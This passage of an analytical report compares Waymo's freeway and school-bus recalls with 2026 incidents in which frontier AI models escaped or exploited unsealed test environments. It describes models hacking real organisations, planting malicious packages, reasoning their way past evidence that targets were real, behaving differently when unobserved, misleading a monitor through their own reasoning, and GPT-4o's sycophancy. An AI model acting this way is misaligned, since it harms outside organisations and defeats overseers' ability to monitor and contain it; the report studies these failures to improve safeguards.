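| 1 October to 6 November | At least eight more cars enter closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo makes a further update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

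In the Bay Area, the cars had either failed to recognise the work zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. According to the filing, the June update was meant to improve recognition, correct the priorities and slow a car down when it might be in a work zone. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help. Its return to freeways implies that it judged the changes sufficient.

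The 13 entries in spring happened on only three dates. Many cars running the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 13 entries are closer to three independent failures. The filing lists no other dates in the roughly six months of freeway service before the May withdrawal, which gives a rate of about one date every two months. At that rate, even if nothing had improved, there was about a 20% chance of no entries in the 14 weeks between the return to freeways and the first October event. The quiet summer was therefore weak evidence that the repair had worked.

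The triggers also kept changing. In April the cars missed signs on ramps, and in May they drove between cones. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, on 6 November a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. The June update had improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a work zone. A rolling police block with no cones may have been just outside what the update covered.

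Potter reports that the DMV dated an incident involving three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, while Wilkins reports that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days after the update of 6 November. These may be the same cars, with one date wrong, or two separate groups. If the later date is right, the 6 November update, the second, also failed to stop the problem, although Waymo described it as a way to reduce exposure and not as a complete repair.

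The DMV based the restriction on the failed repair. Its spokesperson told KQED that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the events of 18 May. California will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective. Waymo went further than the order required and withdrew its driverless cars from freeways in every market.

Waymo filed another recall the same day in November, for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. A car following a police officer's directions had been in a collision after something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November but was still working on a remedy for closed freeway lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

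### Waymo's defence and the open investigations

Waymo says that none of the entries into closed freeway lanes caused a collision or an injury, and it has called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents". It describes the recalls as standard steps in improving its technology. It also cites its overall crash record and told FOX Business in May that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day.

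The last figure implies that the cars passed through about 380,000 construction zones between 11 April and 18 May, so the 13 entries amount to one in 29,000. But the figure covers every kind of road, and a lane closure on a city street is a different test from one on a freeway. Counting only the freeway closures the cars met would be more relevant and would give a higher rate. "Isolated" is also hard to accept for a failure that recurred after a recall. Waymo's statement that nobody was hurt is stronger, but workers on foot in a closed lane have little protection from a car travelling at speed, and Waymo had no control over where they were standing.

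Several investigations could change these judgements. NHTSA's recall query should establish why cars kept passing school buses after the November 2025 update. The NTSB is also investigating the Austin incidents, and had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026. Both agencies are examining why a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Education Week (2026) reported that the child had minor injuries.

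### What limited the harm

Outsiders found much of the evidence. NHTSA's first school-bus investigation began with a media report, and Austin's count came from cameras on the buses. These sources matter because federal rules require companies to report certain crashes, but a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone may never trigger a report. The Santa Monica investigation began with a mandatory crash report, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Waymo's monitoring also found the school-bus fault, but a camera on the bus has an advantage over monitoring based on the car's own sensors because it records the stop arm whether or not the car has recognised it.

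Withdrawing from a road type was the fastest effective measure. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the April flood and on the day after the Bay Area entries. The school-bus software fix reached the last car eight weeks after the first known event, and violations continued afterwards. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a freeway work zone, even if it detects cones poorly. Narrowing the ODD is therefore a strong argument about untested situations, provided the car can locate the boundary without recognising the hazard. It can do this for freeways because they are on the map, but for flooded roads it can do so only when the forecast is accurate.

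A suspension during school hours is also easy to apply, because it requires only a clock. The event of 12 January happened during hours when the Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road, so agreeing to the request would have prevented it. A suspension would not have covered every bus journey, and it would have left passengers without a ride at busy times. But it could have ended as soon as Waymo had shown that the repair worked, by counting the buses its cars met and how many of them the cars passed.

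Withdrawing from freeways provides protection only while the withdrawal lasts. When Waymo returned to freeways in June, its argument again depended on the software repair, which proved inadequate a few months later. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The specialists can take over before a car enters a closed lane, and engineers can then simulate what the car would have done. This provides evidence about the next repair without putting road workers at the same risk.

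The recalls also came early for the car industry, which has often waited for a pattern of accidents. Waymo filed the school-bus recall before any collision, the flood recall after a single event with an empty car, and both freeway recalls before any reported injury. The recall for hand-directed traffic, however, followed a collision. Acting on near misses gave Waymo several chances to get its repairs right before anybody was hurt, and it needed more than one attempt to fix the problems with school buses and work zones.

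## Frontier-model incidents and the claims they tested

AI developers test dangerous abilities in sealed computing environments, much as car companies practise dangerous manoeuvres on closed tracks, so that mistakes do little harm. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models had entered real organisations' systems during such tests, either because the model broke out of the environment or because the environment had not been sealed.

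### The claim that the test environment is sealed

An inability argument requires tests of the most a model can do, so evaluators of hacking skills switch off the safeguards that normally block an attack. Only the containment of the test environment then protects outsiders. Anthropic accepts in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that such testing is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

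In some of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude models had internet access even though the prompts told them they did not. This happened because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the evaluations. They were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July and added a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

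| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine after its own target became unreachable | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
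| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, then used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after failing to reach its target | It concluded that the system was real and stopped |

Anthropic did not notice the incidents when they happened. The earliest dates from January, but Anthropic began looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either.

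The first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January incident. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is only a modest test of how well a search works. A search that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one that catches three-quarters would find them all about 32% of the time.

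During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) adds that the models used one shared internal service both to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate and to reach the internet. A single weakness therefore defeated two barriers. OpenAI began its security response the day after the shared service became unstable and stopped.

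Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on US Representative Lieu's website. Google has also confirmed a case, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies.

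At Anthropic and Meta, the connection was open by mistake, and an engineer could have discovered this by trying to load a web page from inside the test. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models therefore did not technically escape. OpenAI's models did escape, which is a harder problem because the strength of containment needed depends on how good the model is at breaking out, and that is close to what a cybersecurity evaluation tries to measure. A developer who underestimates the model will make the containment too weak and may learn of the mistake only when the model gets through it.

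### A combination that no test contained

Anthropic's incidents could happen only when a model capable of breaking into real systems was falsely told it had no internet access while it had a live connection. None of these conditions is strange alone, since capable models had done many exercises in which the statement was true, and customers routinely let Claude models use the internet. In some runs, the model also could not reach its intended target. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

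Evaluators would have had trouble listing this scenario because it includes their own mistake, and people tend to list the test environments they think they have built. The evaluators might still have found it through a hazard analysis of the testing process, if they had gone through each statement in the prompt and considered what the model would do if that statement were false.

Once Anthropic knew about the combination, its researchers easily reproduced the failure in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or planting malicious software, in 82% of runs. At that rate, two runs of this exercise before release would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem. The true rate may well be lower, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.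 Even so, the dangerous behaviour was common in this situation, and the evaluators missed it because they had never sampled the situation.

The January incident also involved a failed fallback. The Opus 4.6 model had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort it, but another configuration mistake stopped the abort command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, but in between it looked for other ways to finish and broke into an outside machine. As with the Waymo cars that waited at dark junctions for an assistant, the fallback depended on a system that wasn't ready when it was needed.

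### The claim that good behaviour carries over

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been misinformed, and they seemed to attack real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, and it now says it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It identifies two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

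The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers took the outputs the model had received during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for about 1% in the original run. The model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task.

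The researchers then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When they added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package, it wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it continued about as often as before. When told explicitly that it was connected to the public internet, it did not publish by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% versus 13%) when researchers told it that its operators would not read the answer.

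Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, it acted against the company's system 69% of the time, and evidence that the business was genuine barely changed this. A notice forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model would have done well on an evaluation that checked only whether it could tell real systems from simulated ones.

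A single good result can be misleading. In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from a run in which its most recent model, the internal research model, stopped once it had identified its target as real. When researchers later replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome was probably lucky.

Task length also mattered. When researchers reminded Mythos 5, immediately before a harmful step, which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time. It stopped 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the step. The incident ran to nearly 1,900 actions. A short evaluation, in which the instructions are always recent, could therefore overstate how safely the model would behave during a long task.

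Here, two of the models mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic suggests that because much of its training takes place in simulations, a model in doubt may be inclined to conclude that it is in one. This makes both good and bad evaluation results hard to interpret, since a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well, or may behave badly because it has correctly concluded that nobody can get hurt.

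Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but its own follow-up tests give some reason to doubt this. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 simulated programming tasks that were unrelated to cybersecurity but could not be finished without probing or escaping the sandbox. The model tried to escape in 59% of runs. People often give models tasks that turn out to be impossible, and Anthropic doesn't know how often the other conditions that provoked the harmful actions occur in deployment.

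The UK AI Security Institute reported a related case in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The access did not result from a containment failure, so better containment alone would not address the behaviour.

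### What the earlier assessments had reported

Anthropic had seen milder versions of both problems and described them in the system cards it publishes with new models. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical and then found reasons to take part in it. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials during a task. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as more severe cases of known failures and says they changed its view of how serious the consequences could be.

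That defence is reasonable, but it also means the company had near-failures on record and underestimated what they could lead to. Its pre-release audit of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September, Anthropic tested part of the monitoring described in its August risk report by running it on the incident transcripts. The monitor, a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

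The model's own reasoning led it into a mistake, and the same text misled the monitor. A shared failure like this undermines an argument from several independent layers. The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic tested, but the company had switched them off for the evaluations. It built its new monitors for sandbox escapes, which catch this behaviour reliably, only after the incidents.

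### The claim that the tests measure what matters

An older incident tested a different premise. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

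OpenAI's evaluations before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and OpenAI released the update.

The flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, not in response to rare inputs. OpenAI's tests contained many such conversations but did not measure flattery, so adding more and scoring them in the same way would not have helped. One measure may even have favoured the flattery, because people tend to enjoy it and a trial of which version users prefer can count it as an improvement. OpenAI suspected that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

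Anthropic made a similar choice with Mythos 5. It trained two versions, one with and one without early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. It had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until it investigated the incidents. Both companies gave more weight to a clear preference among users than to weak evidence about a behaviour that neither was measuring properly.

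OpenAI fixed GPT-4o quickly because it could go back to an earlier version with a known record. That is much safer than an untried fix like the one Waymo needed for its school-bus problem. But withdrawing a model affects only future conversations, so it can't undo a break-in at another company or the effects of advice that somebody has already followed.

### OpenAI's September breach

OpenAI had already tried to repair its containment once. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training over the summer, during which the company strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It aimed to design the controls so that no single compromise could give a model unauthorised internet access.

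On 20 September, an agent in a training task reached the live internet when it was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI wrote in its incident report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

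The first assumption was false, but the second held. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI still took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Its August rules had told staff to pause any activity flagged as a likely breach of a critical security boundary if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If those rules covered this run, the response was about two hours late. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed.

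OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools, until 1 October. It was the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Little harm seems to have come from the chatbot queries, so OpenAI was acting on a near miss, much as Waymo did with its early recalls.

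### Which responses repair a premise

Some responses to these incidents make a premise that proved false more likely to be true in future, while others reduce the damage if it is false again.

| Response | Premise it repairs | Damage it limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains frontier models without a live internet connection | The environment is sealed | |
| OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of the containment | The environment is sealed, if engineers close the gaps they find | |
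| OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order | | Shortens a breach |
| OpenAI and Anthropic stop runs automatically when monitors detect internet access | | Shortens a breach |
| Anthropic tests models on exercises with no permitted solution | The tests include this combination | |
| Anthropic expands its alignment training | Good behaviour carries over, if the improvement is real | |
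| OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update | | Ends the exposure |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the new containment. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, each research model works in a restricted sandbox inside a virtual machine, on a network cut off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually attack these barriers. The findings listed in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. It is better to find such gaps through red-teaming than to have a model find them during training, but their variety suggests that the earlier containment had several weaknesses. The red team also can't be stronger than OpenAI's best current model, and the next training run may produce a better one.

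The halt system addresses the slow response in September. A central service called the Control Room can stop a model's output even if the researcher's program has no way to do so. Output from frontier models also stops if the Control Room fails. The 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt, so the time taken to detect a breach still adds to its length. If detection took 15 minutes again and the stop was automatic, a breach like September's would last about 16 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours.

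A large group of agents could take thousands of actions in the 35 seconds before the halt. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its incident, and Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which works out at one action every 19 to 65 seconds. At that pace, a single agent would take one or two actions before the halt, while 10,000 agents, the number OpenAI has used together on one mathematical problem, would take about 5,000 to 18,000.

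Containment repairs the premise only while a model is in research. Once OpenAI's staff start using the model for their work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, along with filters and monitoring. Yet OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. The argument for internal use therefore depends partly on the claim that good behaviour carries over, which Anthropic's incidents put in doubt.

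A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. This commitment is firmer than OpenAI's September statement that safety documentation "should be required". Documentation alone does not fix a flawed argument, and the September run had a safety case whose central premise was wrong. But because OpenAI had written the premise down, its engineers could see at once which part of the argument had failed.

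In the simulated exercise, Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for the older Mythos 5. Both newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The exercise therefore can't show how they would behave if they wrongly reached the same conclusion on the real internet. Anthropic expects that other gaps in its tests remain, and it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

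The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as this month, according to Reuters. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, which could put tests on unreleased models beyond the Commission's reach. An investigation could establish what each company had assumed before its incidents, though it would not directly make any environment safer.

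It is too early to tell whether the repairs work. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, a little over nine weeks ago. Its July and September breaches were about 11 weeks apart. If breaches still came at that average rate, there would be a 43% chance of none since training resumed. Waymo's freeway repair also went a summer without incident before it failed.
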